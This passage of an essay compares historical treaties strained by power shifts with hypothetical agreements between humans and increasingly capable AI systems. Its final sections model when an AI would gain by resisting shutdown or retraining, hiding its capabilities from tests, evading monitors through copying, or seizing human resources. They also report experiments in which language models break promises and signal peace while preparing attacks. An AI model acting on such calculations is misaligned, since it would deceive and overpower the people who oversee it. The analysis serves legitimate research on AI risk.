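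Gorchakov argued that others had already broken the treaty, since Moldavia and Wallachia had united under a foreign prince and foreign warships had entered the Black Sea. He added that ironclad warships had made an unarmed coast more dangerous. He didn't mention France's defeat, and he said Russia would keep the rest of the treaty.

The British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, objected mainly to Russia's method. He replied that Britain would not have refused to discuss the clauses if Russia had asked the other signatories to reconsider them. A British envoy warned Prussia's Otto von Bismarck that Britain would have to fight over the question with or without allies, but the prime minister, William Gladstone, later told Parliament that the government had not authorized this argument.

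Bismarck proposed a conference, which met in London in January 1871. The participants, including Russia, first signed a declaration that no power could free itself from a treaty or change its terms without the consent of the other parties. In March the same governments removed the Black Sea limits. In return, the sultan gained the right to open the straits in peacetime to the warships of friendly powers if the rest of the 1856 treaty was in danger.

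A researcher could code this episode as an abrogation or a renegotiation. The conference turned Russia's abrogation of three articles into a renegotiation and kept the dispute from spreading to the rest of the settlement. But Russia got what it had announced it would take, so the declaration may have been only a face-saving fiction. Russia's later conduct supports that view. In 1886 it ended the free-port status of Batum, which it had promised in another treaty, again without asking first.

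Most rival explanations for Russia's decision don't explain its timing. Alexander II was tsar throughout, and Gorchakov had wanted to remove the clauses since he became foreign minister in 1856. No new enemy had appeared on the Black Sea, and ironclads had existed for a decade. The large recent change was in the strength of the states that might have punished Russia.

That change would barely register in a measure based on Russia's own share of world capabilities. Russia didn't need to grow much, because the coalition against it had collapsed. Russia was also slow to use its new freedom. When it went to war with the Ottomans in 1877, it still had no seagoing battle fleet in the Black Sea and relied heavily on torpedo boats and armed merchant ships. The clauses seem to have mattered at least as much for Russia's standing as for its defence.

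### China, Britain and Hong Kong

Britain and China signed the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong in December 1984 and registered it with the United Nations the next year. Britain agreed to hand over the territory on 1 July 1997. China declared that Hong Kong would have a high degree of autonomy except in foreign affairs and defence, with its own legislature, independent courts and freedoms of speech, press and assembly. These policies were to remain unchanged for 50 years.

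The economic balance then reversed. At market exchange rates, Britain's economy was well over one and a half times the size of China's in 1984, but by 2020 China's was more than five times the size of Britain's. On the CINC score, however, China was already several times as strong as Britain at signing, because the score counts people and soldiers.

In Hong Kong itself, the military balance had never been close. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, recalled Deng Xiaoping telling her in 1982 that he could take the territory in an afternoon. Britain's lease on most of the land was also due to end in 1997. So China could already overrule Britain in Hong Kong when it signed, before the later growth of its economy.

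The more important shift may have been that China came to need Hong Kong less. In 1997 the territory was the main route for foreign capital into the mainland, and its economy was about 18 percent the size of the mainland's. By 2020 the figure was under 3 percent. Hong Kong was still a valuable financial centre, but a loss of investor confidence there would have hurt China much less than before.

On 30 June 2017, the day before the twentieth anniversary of the handover, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang called the Joint Declaration a "historical document" that no longer had any practical significance. He said it did not bind the central government's management of Hong Kong and gave Britain no right to supervise the territory. Britain replied that the declaration was a legally binding treaty that remained in force.

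Three years later, after months of mass protests in Hong Kong in 2019, China's national legislature imposed a security law on the territory, bypassing Hong Kong's legislature. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces with sentences of up to life in prison. It set up a mainland security office outside the jurisdiction of the local courts and allows trials on the mainland in some cases.

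| Question | China's position | Britain's position |
|---|---|---|
| Are the promises on autonomy owed to Britain? | No. They were China's own statement of policy, and Britain's role ended with the handover | Yes. Both governments agreed to implement them, and the treaty makes all its parts equally binding |
| May China make security law for Hong Kong? | Yes. National security is a matter for the central government and an internal affair | This law breaches the promised autonomy and threatens the promised freedoms |
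| Is the treaty still in force? | It has no practical significance | Yes, until at least 2047 |

Britain has a much stronger argument on the first question. The passage on autonomy begins as a declaration by China alone, but in a later paragraph both governments agree to implement the declarations and annexes. That paragraph would seem to have no meaning if Britain had no legal interest in the promises. The promises also cover the 50 years after the handover, so they can't have expired on the day it took place.

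The second question is harder to decide, at least in part. The treaty leaves defence to China and public order to Hong Kong, but it doesn't specify which of these categories includes subversion. China can reasonably claim some role in protecting national security. It has a weaker case for an office that local courts can't review and for trials outside Hong Kong, because the treaty guaranteed the territory independent judicial power, including final judgment.

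No court has ruled on any of this. The declaration has no clause sending disputes to a tribunal, and China does not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Britain suspended its extradition treaty with Hong Kong and opened a route to citizenship that more than 150,000 people have used to move to Britain. In March 2021, after China also rewrote Hong Kong's election rules, Britain declared China in ongoing breach of the declaration. At the UN Human Rights Council in 2020, 27 countries criticized the security law and 53 supported China.

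Neither government has ended the treaty, so this is a case of alleged violation rather than abrogation. It is also close to a pure commitment problem, because Britain's leverage ended on the day China's main promises took effect, and both sides knew when they signed that it would.

But a commitment problem alone doesn't explain why China waited until 2020. China's economy overtook Britain's in about 2006. Hong Kong's government had tried to pass a security law in 2003 and gave up after huge protests, and Beijing did not impose one then. The 2019 protests and a leadership under Xi Jinping that was less willing to tolerate dissent explain the date better than any economic statistic, though China's growth probably made the decision easier.

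### India, Pakistan and the Indus

The partition of India in 1947 divided a river system that irrigated both new countries, and left India upstream. The two governments signed a treaty in 1960 after nine years of negotiation with help from the World Bank, which also signed it, according to a World Bank fact sheet (2018).

India received the three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones. Rediff's *India informs Pakistan why it suspended Indus Water Treaty* (2025) gives the annual flow as about 33 million acre-feet for the eastern rivers and about 135 million for the western ones, so the eastern rivers carry about a fifth of the total. *The Indus Waters Treaty* requires India to "let flow" the western rivers, except for specified uses such as limited irrigation and hydroelectric plants. India also agreed to pay £62.06 million towards canals and other works to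 replace the water Pakistan was losing. The treaty has no exit clause and stays in force until both countries agree to end it.

The Indus Waters Treaty survived wars between India and Pakistan in 1965 and 1971. But by early 2025, India had been asking Pakistan for about two years to discuss changes, according to SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack, which Pakistan denied. The next day India announced it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably gave up its support for cross-border terrorism.

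In a letter to Pakistan on 24 April, India gave further grounds for the suspension. It said that insecurity had kept it from fully using its rights under the treaty, and it cited population changes and the need for clean energy as reasons to reassess the obligations. It also said that Pakistan had broken the treaty by refusing to negotiate changes. Pakistan rejected the suspension and, Rediff reports, said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war.

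#### The arbitral rulings

A case about Indian hydroelectric plants was already under way. In 2016 Pakistan had asked for a Court of Arbitration, a panel of lawyers and engineers that the treaty provides for, while India had asked for a neutral expert to consider largely the same questions. The World Bank paused both appointments, then let both go ahead in 2022. India has refused to take part in the court's proceedings because it says the court is illegally constituted. The court unanimously rejected India's objections in 2023.

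In June 2025 the court held that India could not stop the case by announcing an abeyance. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025) explains that a party cannot unilaterally remove a tribunal's authority once proceedings have begun. The court did not decide whether the abeyance itself was lawful. It held a three-day hearing on that question in April 2026, and India did not appear, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026).

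On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the abeyance had no legal effect and that the treaty remained fully in force. The judges worked from India's letters and public statements because India had made no submissions. The fullest account is ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026).

| India's ground, as the court understood it | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No rule lets a state suspend a treaty because it is sovereign |
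| Pakistan refused to negotiate changes | The treaty contains no duty to negotiate them, and Pakistan had shown some willingness to talk |
| Pakistan obstructed Indian projects with objections | The treaty gives Pakistan the right to object |
| Pakistan sponsors terrorism | Even if true, this would not be a material breach of a treaty about water, and India has gone on building plants |
| Circumstances have fundamentally changed | Each change was foreseeable, not central to the parties' consent, or did not radically alter India's obligations |

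The changes in the last row were population growth, energy needs, better dam technology, terrorism and climate change. None was a change in the balance of power, so the ruling doesn't directly settle whether a power shift could ever qualify. The judges also considered two grounds outside treaty law. They found no current armed conflict between the countries and said this kind of treaty would survive one anyway. They rejected the idea that the abeyance was a lawful countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act that a state uses to make another state comply with its obligations.

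The court also ordered India not to pour concrete above certain levels at its Ratle plant until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design. The expert's ruling is expected in July 2027, according to *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026).

India rejected the award within hours and said the treaty remained in abeyance. In November 2026 Pakistan's envoy was still contesting the abeyance at the United Nations, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan rejects India's move to hold Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance* (2026). India's ambassador responded, as Hindustan Times' *‘Misuse discussion for propaganda’* (2026) reports.

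#### Leverage without much extra water

The abeyance has had little effect on water flows so far. India can use little more of the western rivers until it builds reservoirs, according to Hindustan Times' *17 months after abeyance* (2026). Vatsa's *India-Pakistan Water Row* (2026) notes that India now has more freedom to work on projects there, but that large-scale storage or diversion is still years away.

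India's immediate gain is bargaining power. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, says in *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters* (Krishnan, 2026) that holding the treaty in abeyance gives India new leverage over Pakistan's conduct on terrorism, and that the treaty will not return in its present form. India seems to be refusing to perform the treaty in order to press for renegotiation. The lack of an exit clause probably contributed, since India had no lawful way to leave and could not make Pakistan agree to new terms.

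Whether power had shifted depends on the starting date and on whether East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh in 1971, is counted. At market exchange rates, India's economy was roughly ten times the size of West Pakistan's in 1960, five or six times the size of Pakistan's in 2000, and is about ten times its size today. By this measure, the ratio has hardly changed since the treaty was signed but has nearly doubled since 2000. If East Pakistan is included, India's economy was only about five times the size of Pakistan's in 1960, so the ratio has roughly doubled since then too.

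India considered leaving the Indus Waters Treaty after an attack on its parliament in 2001, but stayed in. It suspended routine meetings about the rivers after an attack on an army base in 2016, and it suspended the whole treaty in April 2025, after the Pahalgam attack. A growing advantage over Pakistan would fit this sequence. So would a change in what Indian governments wanted. Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, said after the 2016 attack that blood and water could not flow together. I would not put much weight on either explanation alone, and neither explains the timing of the 2025 suspension without the Pahalgam attack.

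### The Mine Ban Treaty

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines and requires them to destroy their stocks within four years. A member can leave by sending notice, with a full explanation, to the other members, the United Nations Secretary-General and the Security Council. The exit takes effect after six months or, if the state is then in an armed conflict, when the conflict ends.

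In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Finland followed in April. All five parliaments approved by large majorities, and the five governments gave notice between June and August. Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, in February 2026.

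The United Nations Secretary-General and several members criticized the decisions and warned that they would weaken protection for civilians, but none could say that the five had broken the treaty. A withdrawal by Ukraine could not take effect while it was at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and other members objected.

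Changes in the departing states' own power explain very little here. Finland became better protected in 2023, when it joined NATO. Russia is not a member of the treaty, and it already had large numbers of mines and a much bigger army than any of the five when they joined the treaty. The biggest change was in how the five expected Russia to use its forces, after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and used mines there on a vast scale.

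Threats weaken a state's commitment to a treaty that limits its weapons, whereas researchers expect alliances to weaken when the danger recedes and members lose interest. This is because a threatened state has more use for both an ally and a weapon it has given up.

Threat is also only part of the explanation, because states with a similar reason to worry can disagree about whether a weapon is acceptable. Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it chose to stay in the treaty. Its short, remote border makes mines less useful to it, but Norway had also helped create the ban, and its government openly regretted Finland's exit.

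### Rush–Bagot and the Great Lakes

At the end of the War of 1812, Britain and the United States were racing to build warships on the lakes between Canada and the northern states. At Kingston, Britain had launched a ship with more than 100 guns that could not reach the sea from the lake. The race was expensive for both countries, and in April 1817 Richard Rush, the acting US secretary of state, and Charles Bagot, the British minister in Washington, ended it with an exchange of notes.

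Each side could keep one vessel on Lake Ontario, two on the upper lakes and one on Lake Champlain. None could exceed 100 tons or carry more than one 18-pound cannon. Either government could end the agreement on six months' notice.

In 1817 the United States had fewer than half as many people as the United Kingdom. By 1900 it had nearly twice as many and made about twice as much steel. Its share of world power and its strength relative to Britain had both risen far beyond any threshold researchers use. A model based on change since signing would have predicted a high risk of abrogation for most of the nineteenth century.

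The agreement did come under strain. Britain put extra armed vessels on the lakes during the Canadian rebellions of 1837–38. In 1844 the United States stationed the *Michigan*, an iron steamer several times the permitted size, on Lake Erie, and Britain protested. Both governments were technically in violation at times, but neither treated the other's breach as a reason to end the agreement.

The agreement came closest to ending in 1864, when Confederate agents used Canada as a base for raids on Lake Erie and in Vermont. The United States gave the required six months' notice in November, which in effect served as a warning. Canadian authorities then tightened control of the border, and in March 1865 Secretary of State William Seward withdrew the notice, telling Britain that the United States would keep the agreement.

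Later governments kept the limits but changed how they applied them. Around the Second World War, the United States and Canada exchanged notes that let lakeside shipyards build warships for use at sea. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the two countries accepted machine guns on US Coast Guard vessels as law enforcement equipment. If they read the 1817 text literally, it would not permit many of the vessels now on the lakes.

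The agreement probably lasted mainly because the stakes were low. As the United States grew, it could threaten Canada with armies and railways, so a few gunboats on the lakes would have added little. It also seems to have helped that the limits were equal in practice as well as on paper, unlike those in the Black Sea, and did not remind either side of a defeat. Trust is a weaker explanation for the early decades, since Britain spent heavily on Canadian forts and a military canal in the 1820s and 1830s.

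Another treaty between the United States and Britain helps separate these explanations. In 1850 each promised not to seek exclusive control of a canal across Central America. By 1900 the United States badly wanted a canal and was strong enough to build one, and Congress was considering a bill to go ahead regardless of the treaty. In 1901 Britain agreed to a replacement that let the United States build and control the canal alone. The same power shift left the Great Lakes agreement standing but forced a renegotiation over the canal, which was worth much more. This fits the bargaining model, in which terms survive a power shift more easily when less is at stake.

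### Power, regime, threat and preference

| Treaty | Power | Regime or leadership | Threat | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Sea clauses | Decisive for the timing: the enforcing coalition collapsed | No change in Russia | Little recent change | Constant: Russia had always wanted them gone |
| Hong Kong declaration | Made defiance cheaper | Same ruling party, harder leadership | China saw the 2019 protests as a threat | Less tolerance of dissent |
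| Indus Waters Treaty | Plausible, but depends on the starting date | Same constitution, different governing party | The Pahalgam attack set the date | India wanted new terms before the attack |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Minor | No change | Main cause | Helps to explain why Norway stayed |
| Rush–Bagot | A huge shift that did not end the agreement | Same constitution | Nearly ended it in 1864, then faded | Both sides wanted to avoid the expense |

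None of the four treaties came under strain after a regime change of the kind the statistical studies measure. This reflects the choice of cases. Including Russia, which renounced its alliances in 1917 after the Bolsheviks took power, would have given a different impression.

In the first three cases, a government wanted different terms, or came to want them, and had reason to think the other side could do little to punish it for taking them. Power mainly affects that ability to punish. Where the wish for new terms was old and constant, as in Russia, the power shift explains when the government acted. Where the wish was newer, or an attack or protest intervened, the shift may have been necessary, but that is much harder to prove.

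Official reasons are a poor guide to the role of power shifts. Gorchakov cited Romania and ironclads, China cited its sovereignty, and India cited terrorism and clean energy. No government said it was acting because it had become strong enough, so a researcher who coded causes from diplomatic notes would find almost no power shifts. But a stated reason can be true. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty gave one that fits their behaviour well.

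### How much five cases can prove

These five cases were chosen by outcome, four because they ran into trouble and one because it didn't, so they can't show how often power shifts break treaties. Thousands of agreements have outlasted large power shifts without anyone writing about them.

The cases can rule out simple versions of the theory. Rush–Bagot refutes the claim that a large power shift always ends an agreement, and the Mine Ban exits are strong evidence against the claim that states leave only when their own power has changed. Unlike an average, dates and documents can also narrow down the cause in a single case, as they do for Russia in 1870.

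These cases are weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise. If France had beaten Prussia, Russia would probably have tolerated its treaty for longer, as it had for fourteen years. It is far less clear what China would have done in 2020 with a smaller economy. The comparisons between Norway and Finland, and between the lakes and the canal, are more useful because they hold some circumstances roughly constant, but each rests on a single pair.

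None of the five treaties is a military alliance, so they don't test the statistical link between power shifts and broken alliances. They also differ in subject, century and number of parties, and any of those differences could matter more than the ones in the table. The Indus dispute isn't over, so its classification could change. If India and Pakistan sign a new treaty in a few years, the abeyance will look like Russia's circular of 1870, which was an illegal opening move in a renegotiation. It will look more like an abrogation if India builds large reservoirs first.

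## Agreements between humans and AI systems whose capabilities grow

No AI system has yet outgrown an agreement with humanity, so the case for expecting such agreements to break down rests mostly on theory. There are grounds for worry, because AI capabilities can grow much faster than a state's population or steel output. But whether an agreement lasts probably depends less on capability than on how much the AI still needs from people and how much they could harm its interests if the agreement failed.

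### Faster growth than any rising state

Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to anticipate what others will do. He leaves out much stronger systems, since bargaining models are of little use for analyzing a party that could win with almost no losses.

He gives three reasons to expect large power shifts. Developers can improve AI systems fairly predictably by using more data and computing power. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems also increasingly help build their successors, so each improvement could speed up the next.

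Sudden jumps in power may be the most dangerous because they give rivals no time to adjust their bargain. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational rivals may be able to keep adjusting their bargain while power shifts gradually.

Some of the things humans and AI systems would most want to negotiate about would themselves shift power. An AI system might ask for the right to improve itself, and humans might ask for a reliable off-switch. Whichever side concedes would be weaker in the next negotiation, as Finland would have been without its islands in 1939. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would shift power somewhat. Fearon's result on small concessions offers some hope, but only if AI systems improve in small steps.

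Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities and caps on their growth. Better measurement would make the two sides less likely to disagree about who would win a conflict, but it would not solve the commitment problem, which exists even when both sides have complete information. Caps limit the power shift, but they work only if humans can enforce them on every developer, including those that would profit from exceeding them.

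### Small trades instead of one peace treaty

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the fact that the law treats AI systems as property. An owner can switch off or retrain a system whose goals are unsuitable, so a capable system with its own goals has reason to resist. In their model, peace would be better for both sides than mutual conflict, but attacking is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

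A contract not to attack would not help, because after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Giving an AI a legal right not to be shut down would take roughly as much from humans as it gave the AI, so the AI could not trust them to keep honouring that right as its capabilities improved.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might sell a cancer cure in exchange for computing power, under a contract small enough for a court to enforce. Both sides gain from each trade, and an attack would end future trades.

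Suppose trade is worth 5 units a year to an AI, and that it values each year's gains at 95 percent of the previous year's. All present and future trade is then worth 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100, so an attack that would gain it 60 is a mistake. If trade is worth only 2 units a year, the total falls to 40 and the same attack would leave the AI better off.

The argument therefore depends on humans continuing to have something AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein think they might for a long time, even if AI becomes better at every task, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on work that people can do. They accept that contract rights will do little good if that stops being true. They also exclude "high-power" systems, which could reliably overpower humanity.

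They would not give AI systems the right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private. Self-improvement or copying could suddenly change what each side would gain from fighting, and privacy could hide either one. So trade supports peace in their proposal only if something else restrains the power shift.

### How much leverage humans need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, published in November, examines what happens when AI systems need people less and less. The test is whether people end up better off than they were before AI, which is stricter than asking whether there is peace. If an AI is indifferent to human welfare, people can pass that test only if

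needed share < dependence + cost

The needed share is the fraction of all resources that would make people as well off as before AI. Dependence is the fraction of its output that the AI would lose without human cooperation. Cost is the further loss that people could impose on the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its maximum output.

Suppose people need a 0.20 share of the resources and the cost is 0.05. An AI that leaves them that share keeps 0.80 of its maximum output, and it compares this with what it would have if bargaining failed.

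| Dependence | Dependence + cost | AI's output with the deal | AI's output without it | Can people get 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Yes |
| 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.77 | Yes, but only because they can impose a cost |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.85 | No |

The table assumes that 0.20 is also enough to keep human workers and institutions functioning. In the last row, the AI would do better to refuse the deal and accept the damage.

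People may not get a good deal even when one is possible. With dependence at 0.30, the AI would accept any human share below 0.35 but would prefer to give much less. Mohseni shows that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave people with little more than what they need to keep working or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is greater.

AI progress can change each of these numbers. In Mohseni's formula for human welfare, a needed share of 0.20 means that AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. If it made them ten times as productive, the needed share would fall to 0.10, and people could get that share even in the last row. But if the AI's maximum output grew tenfold while the damage people could do stayed the same, the cost would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. The deal in the middle row would then fail, because people could get only 0.185, less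 than the 0.20 they need.

Treating humanity as a single party may also be a mistake. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several groups, those groups will undercut one another until none gains from the trade. A small group that controls the supply of chips could do very well out of AI while most of humanity does badly.

### Why a capability score doesn't measure bargaining power

Mohseni's rule does not include the AI's capability as a separate term. An AI that becomes twice as productive gets twice as much with or without human help, so its reason to cooperate is unchanged if its dependence on humans and its relative losses from conflict stay the same.

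This makes ordinary measures of AI progress a poor guide to bargaining power. Salib and Goldstein cite the March 2026 update of one such measure, the research organization METR's estimate of how long a task leading AI models can complete.

If a company's models could complete tasks twice as long as they could a year earlier, they would still need electricity, chips and people to maintain the data centres, and the company could still switch them off. The company would therefore gain most of any bargaining power the improvement created, rather than its models.

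Mohseni recommends monitoring AI systems' dependence on people as well as their capability. One useful measure would be how long data centres and chip factories could run without human workers. Capability scores may still give an early warning, since AI systems that are good at research could help develop the robots that replace those workers.

### Halting progress that could benefit both sides

Mohseni's model also predicts that humans may stop AI progress even when continuing could make both sides better off. Suppose today's bargain gives humans 60 units and an AI 40. Further progress would raise the total to 300, but the AI would then be strong enough to bargain humans down to 30. If humans can still halt progress, they will halt it and keep their 60.

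A later division of 100 for humans and 200 for the AI would be better for both than halting progress. But humans can't rely on a promise of 100 if the AI will later be able to keep 270. If the AI could bind itself now to giving humans the 100, they would let progress continue.

Mohseni notes that any binding device would have to restrain a party that might later outthink whoever enforced it. The agreement's terms would also reflect the balance of power at signing, so humans should negotiate early. A fixed term followed by renewal would not help much, because the AI would be stronger by then. An AI that cared enough about people would keep the agreement without a binding device.

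The model treats humanity as a single party that can halt progress whenever it chooses, but a halt would require several companies and governments to stop together. Each would have reason to continue if it expected the others to. The greater danger may therefore be that humans fail to halt progress when they should.

Humans may also not know when to stop. If they halt any AI that tests as highly capable, a capable AI has reason to do badly on the tests. In Mohseni's model, an AI benefits from hiding its capability if it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI and the tests catch concealment 70 percent of the time, the AI benefits whenever hiding loses it less than 30.

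An AI that cares about people might hide its abilities for the same reason, so concealment would not prove that it was hostile. This is a serious problem for Goldstein's measurement proposal, because its results would be least reliable when humans most needed them. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. According to Mohseni, Barnett also argues that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who care only about consumption would take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have.

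Mohseni agrees that people would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything they use. But people need land, energy and food, and an AI with open-ended goals could find a use for all the resources that provide them. It could outbid people for those resources. Even if supporting people took few resources, an AI that gave no weight to their welfare would have little reason to do it. Mohseni points out that most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared without a war after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

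Barnett's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that AI systems would attack people than to expect people to keep their standard of living.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic, even about an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants what people produce. If governments can credibly punish theft, the AI will trade. If they can't, people may be able to move to a rival AI's territory, which gives the local AI a reason to take less. If people have nowhere to go, a patient AI will still tax them rather than take everything, because people left with nothing would produce less.

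Suppose taking everything gains the AI 100 units this year and 10 in each later year, while taxation gains it 40 every year. Taxation is better for the AI if it values a unit gained next year at more than two-thirds of a unit gained this year. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take from people. People can refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the AI pays in advance. The AI can't steal goods that don't yet exist, so it may decide to pay.

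Full predation therefore happens only if sanctions, exit and patience all fail. A stronger AI would not necessarily destroy the people it deals with, but the outcomes Thompson describes can still be terrible. By the same logic, he argues, an AI that enslaved people would have reason to feed and educate them because they would produce more.

The main model's weakness is its assumption that human output keeps its value to the AI. If capability grows until the land people occupy is worth more to the AI than the taxes they pay, the AI's patience no longer protects them. A patient AI might also behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. People may not be able to leave for a rival AI either, because rival AIs may be copies of one model and act as a single party. Thompson suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the harm it causes, but they would need to have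 something of value to it.

### States that fear a rival's AI

Governments may face the same commitment problem with one another before anyone has to bargain with an AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether fear of American AI could lead a rival to attack the United States first. They doubt that AI would make one country strong enough to threaten the survival of every other, but a rival might act on that fear anyway. They ask how the United States could credibly promise restraint.

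They identify two obstacles, both familiar from the study of alliances. A penalty large enough to restrain the United States today may look trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Its leaders or their aims may also change, especially once they have such power.

Reputation may be too weak to hold a government to an agreement. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, and other states would be less able to punish a dominant power. Spending money now to show good intentions would also prove little, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from preventing an attack.

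Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about escrow, in which the United States would deposit assets that it would lose if it broke its promise. But dominance could be worth more than any deposit. Building AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or refuse to use them against other states, would be a stronger guarantee. Rivals would still have to check every powerful system they knew of and rule out secret ones, and each system would have to pass the same limits on to its successors.

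The promise may not need to be perfect, because a rival would be uncertain about the threat. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide such an advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if it can, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The combined risk is one in eight. If the promise cuts the chance of use to 25 percent, the risk falls to one in sixteen, which may be enough to make a preventive war unattractive.

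### AI agents that break their word

Experiments show that current AI systems often break promises, but provide only indirect evidence of what happens when power shifts. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) comes closest to a direct test. In it, language models played Diplomacy, a board game in which European great powers negotiate freely and nothing enforces their promises. Over eight games per model, the average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi-K2.

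As models became dominant, they increasingly regarded all the other players as enemies. This is consistent with rising players turning on their partners, but the averages don't separate promises a model broke while ahead from those it broke while behind. The game also rewards well-timed betrayal, so these rates may be a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing aggressive action. One model seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games but won 75 percent of those with a deadline.

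Escalating before a deadline resembles preventive war, but a deadline is not a shift in power. The models' training data presumably included a great deal about such wars, and their responses may have reproduced it. Payne's experiment also tested announced intentions in a crisis, not whether a model would keep an existing treaty.

How often models keep commitments depends heavily on the setting. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of the same Llama model broke about 10 percent of their commitments in a game about a shared resource but almost 99 percent in another game, a difference that a single reliability score for the model would hide.

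Written contracts alone do not solve the problem. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), leading models acting as suppliers broke their contracts with a cooperative customer and made higher profits by doing so in up to 42 percent of games. Models still did not comply consistently when the contracts were easier to fulfil. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), AI agents wrote their own contracts and performed poorly when their positions were unequal.

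In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), having several powers instead of two raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

These results do not isolate the effect of a power shift after an agreement. Researchers could isolate it by letting two AI agents agree on terms and then strengthening one at random, much as Abbink and colleagues varied power shifts among students.

### How far the record of states applies

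The numbers from alliance research do not apply to agreements with AI. The 10 percent threshold refers to a state's share of world material capabilities. An AI system has no such share, and a 10 percent rise in a test score is not equivalent.

Werner's finding about peace settlements is more relevant because it concerns a shift in power between two parties with a history of conflict. Like those parties, humans and AI systems might have to divide resources that both want. But Werner studied states, which can't be copied or retrained as AI systems can.

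If an AI makes a promise and its developer then runs a million copies of it, or retrains it to have different goals, it isn't clear who would still be bound. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals could count as one actor if they can coordinate, but retrained versions may not share those goals. States cannot copy themselves, and the nearest equivalent among them is a revolution, such as the one that brought to power the Soviet government that renounced Russia's alliances in 1917.

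Copying an AI can also spread promise-breaking. Suppose, in Mohseni's model, that faithful versions of an AI leave people 20 percent of the resources and unfaithful versions leave them nothing. If versions multiply in proportion to what they keep, the unfaithful ones take over unless their expected penalty is at least 20 percent. Monitors who catch half of the unfaithful versions and confiscate 30 percent of their resources impose an expected penalty of only 15 percent, which is too small to prevent this.

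Retraining also makes human promises less believable, because it lets humans rewrite an AI's goals. A state can pressure its treaty partner but has no such control over what the partner wants. An AI would have reason to doubt any human promise to leave its goals alone, particularly if it expected its owner to find a better use for the computing power.

Some more general findings probably apply to agreements with AI systems. A binding contract with an AI could still fail if its terms were poor, as binding promises did in the experiments with students. Linking an agreement to trade may help, as it seems to in alliances, but only while both sides value the trade. Rising states have reason to stay in organizations where they can gain influence. That gives some support to Goldstein's suggestion of letting AI systems take part in democratic institutions, although doing so would give them more power.

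The interstate evidence applies more directly to the problem Patell and Guest describe, because both parties are states with governments, armies and other countries watching them. But the usual shift in the data is a modest change in a state's share of world capabilities, and a rival that feared American AI would be worried about a much larger shift.
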